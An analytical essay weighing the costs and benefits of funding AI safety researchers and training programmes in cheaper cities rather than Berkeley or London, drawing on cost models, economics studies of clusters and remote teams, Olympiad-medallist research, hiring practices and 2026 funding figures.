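Suppose each new researcher from the two invented teams works for five years after training. A staff-year still costs $250,000 in Berkeley and $100,000 in the cheaper city, and the cheaper team's training cost includes the outside mentoring.

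| Where the researcher trains and works | Training | Five years of work | Total | Share of Berkeley's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and works in Berkeley | $250,000 | $1.25 million | $1.5 million | 1 |
| Trains in the cheaper city, works in Berkeley | $150,000 | $1.25 million | $1.4 million | 0.93 |
| Trains and works in the cheaper city | $150,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 | 0.43 |

If the graduate moves, the 40 percent saving on training comes to only 7 percent of the total cost, and the donor misses the much larger saving on the years of work. The move doesn't make the cheaper programme worse than Berkeley's, whose graduates earn the same salaries.

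As with AI Safety Camp's graduates, whether those salaries matter to a donor depends on who pays them. Taxpayers pay the staff of the EU AI Office and Mistral pays its own, so AI safety donors don't bear those costs. But the same few funders may pay for both a nonprofit's salaries and the training programme.

In that case, a graduate who could do similar work in either place would have to achieve more than twice as much in Berkeley to justify the move, because the total there is $1.4 million instead of $650,000.

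## Whether distance from the hubs reduces access and output

Some people achieve far more in Berkeley than they would elsewhere, and the usual explanation is access. A team that tests AI models needs access to the companies that build them, and a policy group needs access to officials. Almost every organization needs funders, and researchers learn a lot from colleagues. No city is best for all of these, so how much a team loses by being far from the hubs depends on its work.

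### AI companies and funders

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Outside the hubs, Mistral is in Paris, and several leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, are in Beijing.

Some organizations may find even the other side of San Francisco Bay too far from the major AI companies. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, mentioned in its planning notes that METR was thinking of moving into the city's financial district to be very close to them. But METR tests those companies' models, so it depends on them more than most safety organizations do. An interpretability team in Manila can download an open model and study it without contacts at the company that made it. Travel can also make up for some of the distance. CeSIA went to London for its workshop with AI companies, though it had a partner in Berkeley,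 FAR.AI.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is also in San Francisco. Distant teams do get grants, as WhiteBox did in Manila, but they may get fewer. One commenter in the 2026 forum debate about expensive cities had moved to Paraguay, saved 80 to 90 percent of their earnings there, and used consulting profits to start Sentinel, a group that watches for large-scale catastrophes. Sentinel eventually raised outside money. The commenter thought that living in the United States might have led to more funding and closer coordination with donors, but had felt "evaluated" rather than welcome on visits. Low living costs let the commenter start without a funder, when the project was hardest to explain to one, but distance from donors became a drawback later.

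### Governments

Being in Berkeley doesn't help a policy group meet government ministers. A group that wants to change American federal law needs to be in Washington, which is expensive but outside both hubs. The European Union makes its AI rules in Brussels, and the governments in Paris, Tokyo and Singapore have each set up an AI safety institute. A policy group therefore has to decide which government it wants to influence before it compares salaries.

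The clearest European example is ControlAI, a campaign group in London, which is a capital as well as a hub. According to Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre Haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign about superintelligence, extinction risk and binding regulation, though that support is still far from a law. ControlAI reached the politicians through cold emails, which don't require introductions from other people in AI safety. A group in Warsaw or Madrid could try the same approach with its own parliament at lower cost, though politicians there might be less receptive.

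Safe AI Philippines is a small example of an organization far from the hubs that has had access to lawmakers. One of its graduates added to a House resolution, and the organization itself advised on an AI bill.

China is important to the development of AI but has no center for safety work comparable to Berkeley. *Dorms for AI Safety*, written by someone who lives between London and Beijing, mentions that Concordia and Beijing-AISI already work there but says people aren't flocking to China as they do to Berkeley. It acknowledges that political and cultural constraints make the country difficult to work in. Foreign donors also face difficulty, because Chinese law closely controls what foreign nonprofits can do. If a group has real access to Chinese officials, its cost per staff-year relative to Berkeley hardly matters, because no Berkeley team could do the same work.

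### Colleagues

The benefits of having colleagues nearby are harder to identify. *What's the Theory of Change of "Come to the Bay over the Summer!"?* (2022) tries to list them from one visitor's experience in Berkeley. The visitor heard about many more jobs, grants and fellowships there, and learned who was working on what and where they disagreed. Before the trip, the visitor had planned to become a technical researcher without realizing how much the assumptions behind research agendas differed, and could easily have spent a long time on MIRI's research before deciding that its approach was hopeless. This kind of information affects the value of research more than its quantity, so it bears on premise 4, that outcomes outside the hubs are worth as much as those inside them.

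The author guessed that someone who stayed away and only talked to people influenced by the Bay Area would get less than half of these benefits. A year later, the author called the essay overconfident. Much of the benefit had depended on having a good office and being outgoing, and many visitors benefited substantially less.

A commenter thought that much of the advice amounted to climbing a social ladder, which takes time away from building things or learning relevant mathematics. Some of what a person gains this way also comes at somebody else's expense. If a researcher hears about a fellowship at a dinner in Berkeley and gets it ahead of an equally good applicant in Belgrade, the field is no better off. People's accounts of how much a hub helped their careers will therefore tend to overstate how much it helped AI safety.

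### The debate about living in expensive cities

In the essay that started the 2026 debate, matthes argues that people with spare money can take more risks, such as starting an organization that might fail, spending longer looking for the right job, or taking time off to learn something. A one-bedroom flat near the station in Sheffield, about two hours from London by train, cost matthes £70,000. The move to Paraguay is a more extreme version of the same plan.

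The essay also claims that many people in hubs barely use them. Friends of matthes work from home most days, go to at most two events a month, and often hardly speak to anyone when they visit a shared office. One reply was that 10 or 20 events a year is still a lot, and that a few conversations a week can also be valuable.

The most direct evidence against matthes's view came from a commenter who had spent six months in Oxford and four years in London before moving home to Melbourne. This person still attends one or two conferences a year but suspects "a large drop in impact", because networking, close relationships and chance conversations are so much worse. The time difference makes meetings harder to schedule, and far fewer employers are willing to hire someone so far away. This is one person's impression, but matthes relies on similar evidence from several years in Oxford. Distance may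 also affect the two differently, since Sheffield, unlike Melbourne, is a day trip from London. Another commenter pointed out that England's capital is unusually easy to reach from cheaper cities.

The two sides disagree less once career stage is taken into account. The essay recommends cheap cities mainly to people who already have strong networks, and makes exceptions for people who are new to the field or whose team works in one place. If the essay is right that the benefits of a hub shrink after the first few months, a researcher could spend those months in Berkeley and then leave. The person in Melbourne would presumably disagree, because four years in London plus regular conferences were not enough for them.

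Living in a hub may also cost less than the salaries there suggest. One commenter spending a few months in San Francisco estimated that living there cost $1,100 a month more than in a cheaper European city. More than half of this paid for a shared office membership. The rest was low partly because the commenter slept in a very cheap shared flat and lived on beans, protein powder and leftovers from the office. The extra cost comes to about $13,000 a year, whereas a staff-year costs $150,000 more at the invented Berkeley team than at the cheaper one. Few experienced researchers would live like this, but the example is another sign that hub salaries mostly reflect competition for staff.

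A better location can justify its higher costs with much less than the tenfold gain in Austin's toy model. If an outcome costs $250,000 in Berkeley and $150,000 elsewhere, the two places are equally cost-effective when Berkeley's outcomes are worth 1.67 times as much. Nobody in the debate offered a measurement of the real multiplier, but economists have tried to measure something similar for inventors and scientists.

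### Inventors in technology clusters

Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) is the best-known attempt to test whether inventors patent more when there are more inventors in their field and city. Using American patents filed between 1971 and 2007, Moretti mainly found an elasticity of 0.0676, meaning that an inventor in a cluster twice as large produces about 5 percent more patents. Moretti controlled for differences between inventors, so the result doesn't simply reflect better inventors living in bigger clusters.

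This effect is small. If it held at every scale, an inventor in a cluster a tenth of the size would produce 86 percent as many patents (0.1^0.0676). In a cluster a hundredth of the size, which is roughly how a team of five on its own compares with a hub of 500 people, the figure would be 73 percent.

The link between cluster size and inventors' output may not be causal. In a comment on Moretti's paper, Wiebe (2026) found serious errors in both tests that Moretti used to show causation. One test followed inventors who moved between cities, but its model didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving. When Wiebe corrected this, moving to a larger cluster had no detectable effect. The other test used the growth of firms in other cities to predict a cluster's growth. Because of a coding error, it subtracted one city's figures from another's instead of comparing the same city over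 time. The corrected estimate was not statistically significant. A real effect could still exist, because the data may misclassify some moves, which would hide it.

Wiebe's blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* describes eight smaller problems, two of which matter here. Moretti reported that patents from larger clusters were also better, as measured by citations, but a more standard calculation showed they were worse. Correcting another error made the link between cluster size and patenting much stronger in large clusters than in small ones, so the hubs' advantage over a small city could be bigger than the average elasticity implies. Wiebe began this work because Coefficient Giving hired him to extend Moretti's paper, which was its main evidence on technology clusters for funding housing policy.

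Newer evidence supports at least some causal effect. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall Meets Bartik*, studied top inventors, meaning the 5 percent with the most patents over the previous ten years, who moved within the United States between 1977 and 2009. Top inventors may choose places that are already thriving, so Murata and Nakajima used differences in state income tax to predict where the inventors would move. One additional arrival raised the patent output of inventors already in the area by 6 percent. The gain was 4 percent for local inventors who had neither worked at the same organization as the newcomer nor shared a patent with them.

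That is a large effect for one person, but it can't hold everywhere. The area around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, gained 724 top inventors over the 33 years, or about 22 a year. If each had raised output by 6 percent, a typical year's arrivals would have more than tripled the output of everyone already there. An arrival probably raises output by a larger percentage in places that get few. For AI safety, this suggests that a cheaper city might gain a lot from one excellent senior researcher, even if it never becomes a large hub.

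Patents are a poor proxy for AI safety research. Companies file many of them for legal reasons, whereas safety researchers publish most of their work online, where someone in Belgrade can read it as soon as someone in Berkeley. That should make distance matter less. But AI safety is a young field whose researchers disagree about what is worth doing, so private conversations may matter more than in a mature industry.

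### Teams that work remotely

Other research compares teams that work together in person with teams that work remotely. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022, published in *Nature* in 2023), Lin, Frey and Wu examined 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores very high on this measure, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores below zero because people who cite it usually also cite its predecessors.

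Lin and colleagues found that 28 percent of papers by teams in a single city were disruptive, compared with 22 percent for teams spread over more than 600 kilometers. For patents, the figures were 67 and 55 percent. Most of the gap for papers comes from differences between the teams. After controls for field, period, team size, experience and the individual authors, the share of disruptive papers fell with distance only from 20.4 to 19.5 percent. Papers by distant teams also got more citations on average, so a donor who measured success by citations would favor distant teams.

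Time zones explain only part of the uncontrolled gap. Remote teams within one time zone produced disruptive papers 24 percent of the time, so two thirds of the drop from 28 to 22 percent occurred without any time difference.

Remote teams might have fewer new ideas because scientists are less likely to help conceive the research when they work remotely. According to statements of who did what on nearly 90,000 papers, the same scientist helped conceive the research 63 percent of the time when working with people in the same city and 51 percent when working remotely. The drop was greatest for junior people. In teams that shared a city, any two authors had about a 34 percent chance of conceiving the research together, however different their standing. In remote teams, the chance was only 23 percent when one author had far more citations than the other.

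In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) followed teams whose members started at one institution and later split up. After the split, a team was 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive research, compared with an average likelihood of about 10 percent. But the effect faded in the 2010s and even became positive, which Chen and colleagues attribute to better tools such as video calls and shared documents. Lin and colleagues, who also include Frey, found a penalty in every period, including the 2010s. Chen and colleagues define remote teams by institution and count only the top tenth of papers as disruptive, whereas Lin and colleagues define remote teams by city.

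These results compare local teams with remote ones, not hubs with other places. Five people who share an office in Belgrade count as a local team, and a Berkeley organization with staff in six countries counts as a remote one. The results are more relevant to how a team outside the hubs works with people inside them. If junior researchers in Manila rely on a senior mentor in Berkeley, they may carry out the mentor's ideas instead of learning to develop their own.

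### Whether the effects reach the break-even ratio

The invented training team in Berkeley costs $250,000 per attributable outcome, and the one outside the hubs costs $150,000. These costs already account for how many additional researchers each team produces, but not for any difference in how valuable those researchers are. Berkeley would be the better buy only if distance reduced the value of the cheaper team's researchers by more than 40 percent.

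| Effect | Output in the weaker setting as a share of the stronger |
|---|---|
| Cluster a tenth of the size (Moretti) | 0.86 |
| Cluster a hundredth of the size (Moretti) | 0.73 |
| Disruptive papers, distant or local team, no controls (Lin and colleagues) | 0.79 |
| The same, with controls (Lin and colleagues) | 0.96 |
| Junior and senior authors conceiving research together, remote or local (Lin and colleagues) | 0.68 |
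| Disruptive research after a team splits (Chen and colleagues) | about 0.8 |

None of these effects is large enough on its own to bring the ratio down to 0.6. With Moretti's elasticity, the hub would have to be about 1,900 times as large as the other cluster, which is impossible in a field that had roughly 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. But if the elasticity were 0.11, a hundredfold difference in size would be enough. An elasticity that high is possible, because Wiebe found the link to be much stronger in large clusters.

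A team could also suffer from several effects at once. For a team that works remotely and is in a cluster a hundredth of the size, multiplying the fractions that remain after each loss gives 0.73 × 0.79 = 0.58, just below the break-even ratio. This uses the uncontrolled estimate for remote work; the controlled estimate gives 0.70. Multiplying probably exaggerates the loss, because part of the benefit of a large cluster is the chance to work with others in person.

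The break-even ratio is less certain than the studies' findings because it assumes that 60 percent of the cheaper team's placements are counterfactual, compared with 40 percent of Berkeley's. If the share is 40 percent for both teams, the cheaper team's outcomes cost $225,000 each and the ratio rises to 0.9. Berkeley would then be the better choice if the cheaper team's cluster were a tenth the size of Berkeley's. For the two research teams that each spend $1.25 million on computing and similar costs, the ratio was 0.7, which leaves little room for a loss from distance. The studies therefore support cheaper locations fairly well for training and other work with low computing costs, provided that the programmes reach people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

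Visits could restore some of the access and output lost to distance. Suppose each of the cheaper team's five staff spends a month a year in Berkeley, at an extra cost of $8,000 per person. The team's full cost, including its unpaid mentoring, rises from $900,000 to $940,000, and the break-even ratio rises only from 0.6 to 0.63. That seems worth the money if the benefits of a hub come as early in a stay as matthes thinks.

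These averages don't apply to work that requires a particular kind of access. If a company will only let evaluators examine an unreleased model in its own offices, a team that can't get there can't do the evaluation, however low its salaries. A more direct test for ordinary research would be to compare AI safety researchers' work before and after they move between cities. Nobody appears to have done this, and with so few people in the field it would be hard to separate the effect of a move from the effect of a better job.

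### Groupthink

Distance may also help, because people who spend all their time together can start making the same mistakes. The essay by matthes suggests, on only anecdotal evidence, that groupthink is more common in the biggest hubs. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* notes that the British and Bay Area communities have different priorities and argues that debate between them has improved the work of both.

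One commenter on the 2022 essay about Berkeley took the opposite view, arguing that the most able people should spend more time together because they do their best work when others around them can recognize how good it is. The commenter thought it was worth accepting that a few groups would get "stuck on crazy" if a few others made unusual progress.

This is a reasonable bet when there are many independent groups, but it is riskier if most of the field belongs to one of them. If the prevailing view in Berkeley is wrong, another team that shares it adds little, and a team elsewhere with a different approach could be worth several times as much. An unusual approach can also come from ignorance, as when a team spends a year on an idea that everyone in Berkeley knows has failed. Distance also doesn't make a team fully independent if it relies on the same funder as everyone else. A donor who wants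 a wider range of ideas should judge a team by its research plans, because its location is only weak evidence of originality.

### Whether new hubs weaken the old ones

A team that does well outside the hubs might still weaken the hubs. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* acknowledges that new centers in other cities could do net harm if they draw people away from the Bay Area, Washington or London, or keep others from moving there. It also notes that people who can set up such a center well probably have other valuable things to do.

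How much this matters depends on how many of the researchers would otherwise have moved to a hub. Suppose a new office in a cheaper city houses ten researchers, each of whom achieves 70 percent as much as they would in Berkeley. Together they achieve as much as seven researchers there. If five of them would otherwise have moved to Berkeley and the other five would have left the field, the office adds the equivalent of two Berkeley researchers. If eight would have moved and two would have left, the field loses the equivalent of one.

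By Moretti's elasticity, each departure also reduces the combined output of the researchers who stay in Berkeley by about 7 percent of one person's output. This lowers the break-even point from seven movers to about six and a half. The reduction would be larger for a senior researcher whom many others learn from.

The founder of an AI safety center in Lisbon found that many of the people it attracted were already in Portugal. According to *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, the founder came from abroad, saw little AI safety work there, and received significant interest once the center existed. It seemed to the founder that these people "just needed somewhere to go". If most of them had jobs or families that kept them in Lisbon, the center drew few people away from London or Berkeley.

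## Whether the talent outside the hubs is weaker or overlooked

The people who came to the Lisbon center wanted to work on AI safety, but a donor would also want to know how good they were. Someone who doubts the talent outside the hubs may mean that few able people live there, that the able ones leave, or that those who stay have nobody to learn from. If able people are rare, it makes sense for a donor to spend more on finding them and to fund fewer teams. If they leave, higher pay might keep some of them. If they lack mentors, paying for senior staff or for stays abroad will help more than another beginners' course.

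Nobody can test these claims directly in AI safety because the field is too young and too small. Economists have come closer to testing them in mathematics, where one competition scores teenagers from more than 100 countries on the same scale.

### Equal scores, unequal careers

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, searched databases of doctorates and mathematical publications for the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants' scores predicted their research many years later. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of getting a mathematics doctorate.

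They then compared participants who got the same score in the same year but came from countries with different income levels. The table shows the gap relative to participants from high-income countries.

| Income group of home country in 2000 | Chance of a mathematics doctorate | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-middle | 4 points lower | 8% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Lower-middle | 10 points lower | 19% fewer | 32% fewer |
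| Low | 15 points lower | 34% fewer | 56% fewer |

(The percentages come straight from a regression on logarithms. Converted exactly, the losses for low-income countries are about 29 and 43 percent.)

The gaps for upper-middle-income countries are small enough that they could be due to chance. Poland and Hungary were in that group at the time, while the Philippines was in the lower-middle-income group. The results are therefore more concerning for Manila than for Warsaw, and they give no reason for concern about Paris.

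The study also partly supports the claim that poorer countries have fewer able people, if "able" means already trained. High-income countries had about 15 percent of the world's population but won 64 percent of the gold medals. Participants from low-income countries scored slightly higher on average than the rest, but each country sends only its best six students, and many of the poorest countries send nobody.

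Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why students from poorer countries fell behind others with the same scores. Poorer countries have worse universities, and a student with little money may need a career that pays sooner. But students there may also train harder for the contest because a medal helps them get into a good university, in which case a score of 30 would indicate less ability, or less interest in mathematics, than the same score in a rich country. Those who didn't become mathematicians don't seem to have moved into other research, since medallists from low-income countries were no more likely than others to work in another academic subject.

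### Medallists who moved

*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) compared about 2,200 medallists from the same years by where they worked in 2016. Among people with the same score, year and home country, those who had moved to the United States had 5.2 times as many citation-weighted publications as those who had stayed at home. The ratio was 2.8 for migrants to Britain and 3.2 for migrants elsewhere. Migrants to the United States were also much more likely to have spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honor in the field, while migrants to other countries had no clear advantage there.

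These ratios overstate the effect of moving, partly because Agarwal and colleagues could trace only 55 percent of the medallists and assumed that everyone else lived in their home country. Mathematicians who publish are easy to find online, so most of the untraced people had probably left mathematics, and counting them as stayers lowers the stayers' average. Suppose that 30 of every 100 medallists moved abroad, 25 stayed, and the other 45 are untraced and never published. A true ratio of 1.9 would then appear as 5.2.

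Missing data probably don't explain the whole gap, though, because most of it is among academics, who are easy to trace. The journal version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), found that most of the gap is between academics in the United States and academics at home, and that differences in how many people became academics matter less.

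The more serious problem is that people may have moved because they were successful. Someone who publishes brilliant work at 30 gets offers from American universities, and controlling for their contest score at 18 doesn't correct for that. Migrants may also be more ambitious. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved differences in talent or motivation could inflate their estimates.

For the two invented teams, a graduate who moves from the cheaper city to Berkeley for five years must achieve a little more than twice as much to justify the cost. The American ratio of 5.2 would be high enough even if the move itself caused only a third of the extra output. But a mathematician who leaves a poor country gains a salary for doing research, a good library and time to think, as well as better colleagues. A donor can pay for the first three in Belgrade. If these account for most of the migrants'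 advantage, an AI safety researcher with a grant has much less to gain from moving than the medallists had.

### Paying people where they are or helping them move

The medallist studies support two opposite policies. If talented people achieve less because of where they live, a donor can pay for them to leave or bring money and mentors to them. The studies give an idea of how much achievement is lost, but they don't compare the costs of the remedies. Agarwal and Gaule suggest scholarships and more recruitment by top universities, but also stronger research and training in poorer countries. Their later article for the IMF (2021) emphasizes making migration easier.

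Agarwal and colleagues surveyed 610 mostly recent Olympiad participants. Of those from developing countries, 66 percent said they would have liked to study in the United States, but only 25 percent did. Money seems to be the main obstacle. Given a hypothetical choice between an unfunded place at a university such as Stanford and a funded place at a lower-ranked one, 81 percent of respondents from developing countries chose the funded place. Few cited the immigration climate as a major reason for not applying to American universities.

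Teaching people online costs less than moving them or hiring mentors locally. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomized trial of online teaching with 620 gifted students from 44 countries. It compared an 18-week online combinatorics course from a leading American training company with an e-book and study plan. The course raised exam scores by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. About half of the students assigned to it barely took part, and only 15 percent kept going to the end, even though the top third of all exam participants would win $500 each. Agarwal and Gaule estimate a large gain of 0.66 standard deviations for a student who took part fully.

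The gains were larger in capital cities and in countries with a strong tradition of advanced mathematics training. If a lack of good teaching had been the main thing holding back students in remote places, they should have gained more than the others instead. The trial didn't include in-person teaching, so it can't show that a local office would do better. But it suggests that a donor who wants to help isolated people should look for a programme that keeps them working, and shouldn't expect a good online curriculum to be enough.

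### How many people leave

Emigration is high in many of the places where salaries are lowest. In *Brain drain or brain gain*, Batista, Han and colleagues (2025) report that 10 to 50 percent of people in highly skilled groups, such as leading academics and engineers, emigrate from many lower-income and smaller countries. At least half of them therefore stay, though those who stay may not be the most talented.

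The chance to leave can also lead more people to acquire the skills. According to the University of Michigan's *Brain drain or brain gain* (2025), a summary of the same review, opportunities for skilled migration can increase the total number of educated workers in a country. Something similar could happen in AI safety. If the prospect of a place at MATS persuades ten people in Belgrade to learn the subject, and three get in and leave, the city still has seven more people who know it than before.

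People who settle in a research hub seldom move back home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions and only ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. Those who return need good opportunities at home. Matt Sheehan, one of the researchers behind those figures, says in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that China offered very few chances to work at the forefront of AI five or ten years ago but offered many in 2025. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went back to China to found Moonshot. AI safety organizations in Manila or Belgrade could likewise give some emigrants a reason to return, but they would have to last long enough for people to build careers in them.

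In richer countries outside the hubs, many skilled people stay. WASP, a large Swedish research programme in AI and software, followed up 236 of its doctoral graduates and found 72 percent of them, about 170 people, in Sweden. That is more than any AI safety organization likely to open in Stockholm would need. But three quarters of those 170 already work in industry, so the organization would have to compete with Swedish companies to hire them.

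### Three professors for $150,000

In an online exchange about AI safety grants, one participant, who was thinking of opening research hubs in cheaper places, wrote that $150,000 a year could hire three top professors from Eastern European universities full time, "and be happy about it". Another replied that a top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would almost certainly get it, and that such people weren't applying.

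A third participant doubted that such low pay could compete. Housing around Dallas costs a third to a fifth as much as in the Bay Area, so $150,000 buys a luxurious life there, but an experienced engineer can find a local job that pays even more. An offer has to beat the person's other offers, even where rent is low. Some professors might accept less because they have families, value their freedom or believe in the cause, but this participant would not want a funding strategy to depend on that.

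The first participant answered that people in Eastern Europe usually don't have such offers. Wages there are low in all fields, and AI safety jobs can often be done remotely and have a better working culture than many universities. On this view, good researchers there are overlooked because they haven't heard of the problem or don't know what the jobs pay.

Both sides can be right about different people. The doubter is right about a machine-learning engineer in Warsaw who could get a remote post paying $100,000 or more. A professor of logic or statistics who has never worked with large models is unlikely to get such a post, and $50,000 may be a large raise for them. The professor would need perhaps a year or more to learn the field, and might dislike it. But three such professors cost a donor the same as one researcher at $150,000, and would produce more in total if each were more than a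 third as productive. Another participant pointed out that professors who can direct their own research also need less supervision than beginners.

A funder could test this by advertising ten grants of $50,000 at universities in Poland, Romania and Serbia and seeing who applied. If strong people applied, the problem was that nobody had told them about such opportunities. If the only applicants were people no other employer wanted, the doubter would be right about pay.

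### The staff the field lacks in 2026

The professors are attractive partly because AI safety is short of senior people. This shortage also keeps juniors out, according to MATS Research's interviews in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so organizations without spare supervisors hire only those who can work almost independently from the start. AI tools have made these organizations even more selective, because juniors often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice. Employers also expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

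Programmes outside the hubs, such as WhiteBox and ML4Good, mostly train beginners, and the field already has many of them. By one estimate from spring 2026, research fellowships alone would produce 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, about twice the number who worked full time in AI safety in 2025. Those who become senior researchers will take years to do so.

Research managers, who guide and support researchers in training programmes, are also scarce. They don't have to be outstanding scientists to do the job well, so a former laboratory head or engineering manager in Prague could be a good candidate. But MATS Research, the best-known employer of research managers, bases its own in the hubs. MATS wants to double its team and fill more than 40 posts a year, according to *Recruiting Lead* (2026), its advert for someone to run its hiring. If most of those posts are in the hubs too, smaller programmes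 elsewhere may lose some of their best organizers to MATS.

Some experienced people want to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals trying to move into the field, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and the rest with leaders and recruiters. One employer received 670 applications for one post, and another regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance, yet posts in the field stay open for months.

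Part of the explanation is that hiring practices put candidates outside the hubs at a disadvantage. The employers MATS Research interviewed rely most on recommendations from people they trust who have worked with the candidate. They give little weight to professors' references, because professors all describe their students as brilliant. Recruiters in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described screening for attendance at the community's events and fluency in its vocabulary, both of which are easier to acquire in a hub. In-person work tests that last several days are also an obstacle for candidates who need a visa or have a job to return to.

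These accounts come mostly from applicants, who have a reason to blame the hiring process, and many came forward because they had read an earlier article on the subject. One employer also reported that candidates with impressive careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, so some of the rejected candidates are weaker than they look on paper. Still, a system that depends on personal references is unlikely to find people equally well everywhere.

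This suggests that an organization in a cheaper city could help by working with experienced local people for several months and then vouching for them, since an employer in Berkeley can't judge them as well from a CV. But the recommendation helps only if employers trust the person who makes it, so one senior researcher who is well known in the hubs and can act as both mentor and referee could do more for a new center than several extra places for beginners.

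### Why a few years' results can mislead

Everything so far concerns typical researchers, but a few exceptional ones produce much of the value in science. In Agarwal and Gaule's 2020 data, the 4,710 Olympiad participants averaged 35 citations, but one of them had 11,062, about 7 percent of the total. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. The science Olympiads, which Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang study in *Finding Young Einsteins*, produce only about 1,000 medallists a year, yet such medallists have won roughly a tenth of the most prestigious science prizes.

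Heavy tails make small organizations very hard to judge. The two invented training teams each produce six additional researchers a year. Suppose that one additional researcher in 20 is exceptional and worth as much as 20 ordinary ones, and that this is true of both teams. The chance that a team produces at least one exceptional researcher in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%

A team of six with no exceptional researcher produces as much as six ordinary researchers. If one member is exceptional, the team's output rises to 5 + 20 = 25, about four times as much. In 39 percent of years, one team has an exceptional researcher and the other has none, so their outputs differ about fourfold or more even though the teams are equally good.

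The Berkeley team costs $1.5 million a year, and the cheaper team costs $900,000, including its unpaid mentoring. Dividing each team's cost by the value of its output gives the cost per ordinary researcher's worth of output.

| What happens in a year | Probability | Berkeley team | Cheaper team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team has an exceptional researcher | 54% | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Only the Berkeley team does | 19% | $60,000 or less | $150,000 |
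| Only the cheaper team does | 19% | $250,000 | $36,000 or less |
| Both do | 7% | $60,000 or less | $36,000 or less |

The cheaper team is assumed to be better value, but in about one year in five it looks like worse value. Even after five years, when each team has produced 30 additional researchers, there is a 16 percent chance that Berkeley's record looks like better value.

Even if the doubters are right that exceptional people are rarer in the cheaper city, they can be much rarer there and the team can still be worth funding. To be as cost-effective as Berkeley's team, the cheaper team needs researchers who are worth 60 percent as much on average. Suppose one in 20 Berkeley researchers is exceptional and worth 20 ordinary ones. The average Berkeley researcher is then worth 0.95 + 1 = 1.95 ordinary ones, so the cheaper team's average has to reach 1.17, which requires only about one exceptional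 researcher in 110. If an exceptional researcher is worth 100 ordinary ones, the cheaper team needs a larger share, about one in 40.

A short record wouldn't be enough for a donor to tell these rates apart. At one in 110, the cheaper team would wait about 18 years on average for an exceptional researcher. Even at Berkeley's rate of one in 20, a team has a 21 percent chance of going five years without one.

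Renewing funding only for young organizations that have already produced a star would therefore be a mistake, because after one year it would cut off 74 percent of teams that are as good as Berkeley's. A single famous graduate is equally weak evidence that a small programme is good. MATS has more than 500 alumni, enough for their successes to provide some evidence about its training, but a programme with 13 graduates is too small for that.

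Donors can learn more about a small organization from common outcomes than from rare ones. They can read the work of all its participants, ask mentors to compare them with people they have supervised elsewhere, and check how many are still doing research a year later. A programme may produce no exceptional researchers through bad luck, but that doesn't excuse it if nearly all its participants drop out. Donors can also pool results across programmes. Ten similar programmes that each produce six additional researchers a year have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one exceptional researcher among them, so a donor who funds all ten can judge the approach long before anyone can judge a single programme.

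## Whether money or funders' time is scarce

A donor who funds ten small programmes to test an approach also has to judge ten applications. The fifth premise, that money is what the field lacks, doesn't account for this work. If the field has too few people to judge applications, the time needed to check a cheaper team could matter as much as the money the team saves.

### The money in 2026

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the figure was $351 million in 2025 and would pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. (The $409 million mentioned earlier for 2025 covers a wider range of grants.) Manifund estimates that other funders are growing too.

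| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
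| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | 11 |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. Some of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders also give to each other.

Much more may come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company and its employees had committed shares worth about $144 billion to charity at the November 23 price. About $74 billion of this belongs to a company-owned fund, and the rest consists of the company's matching gifts and shares that employees pledged. The seven cofounders have separately pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but those pledges aren't legally binding.

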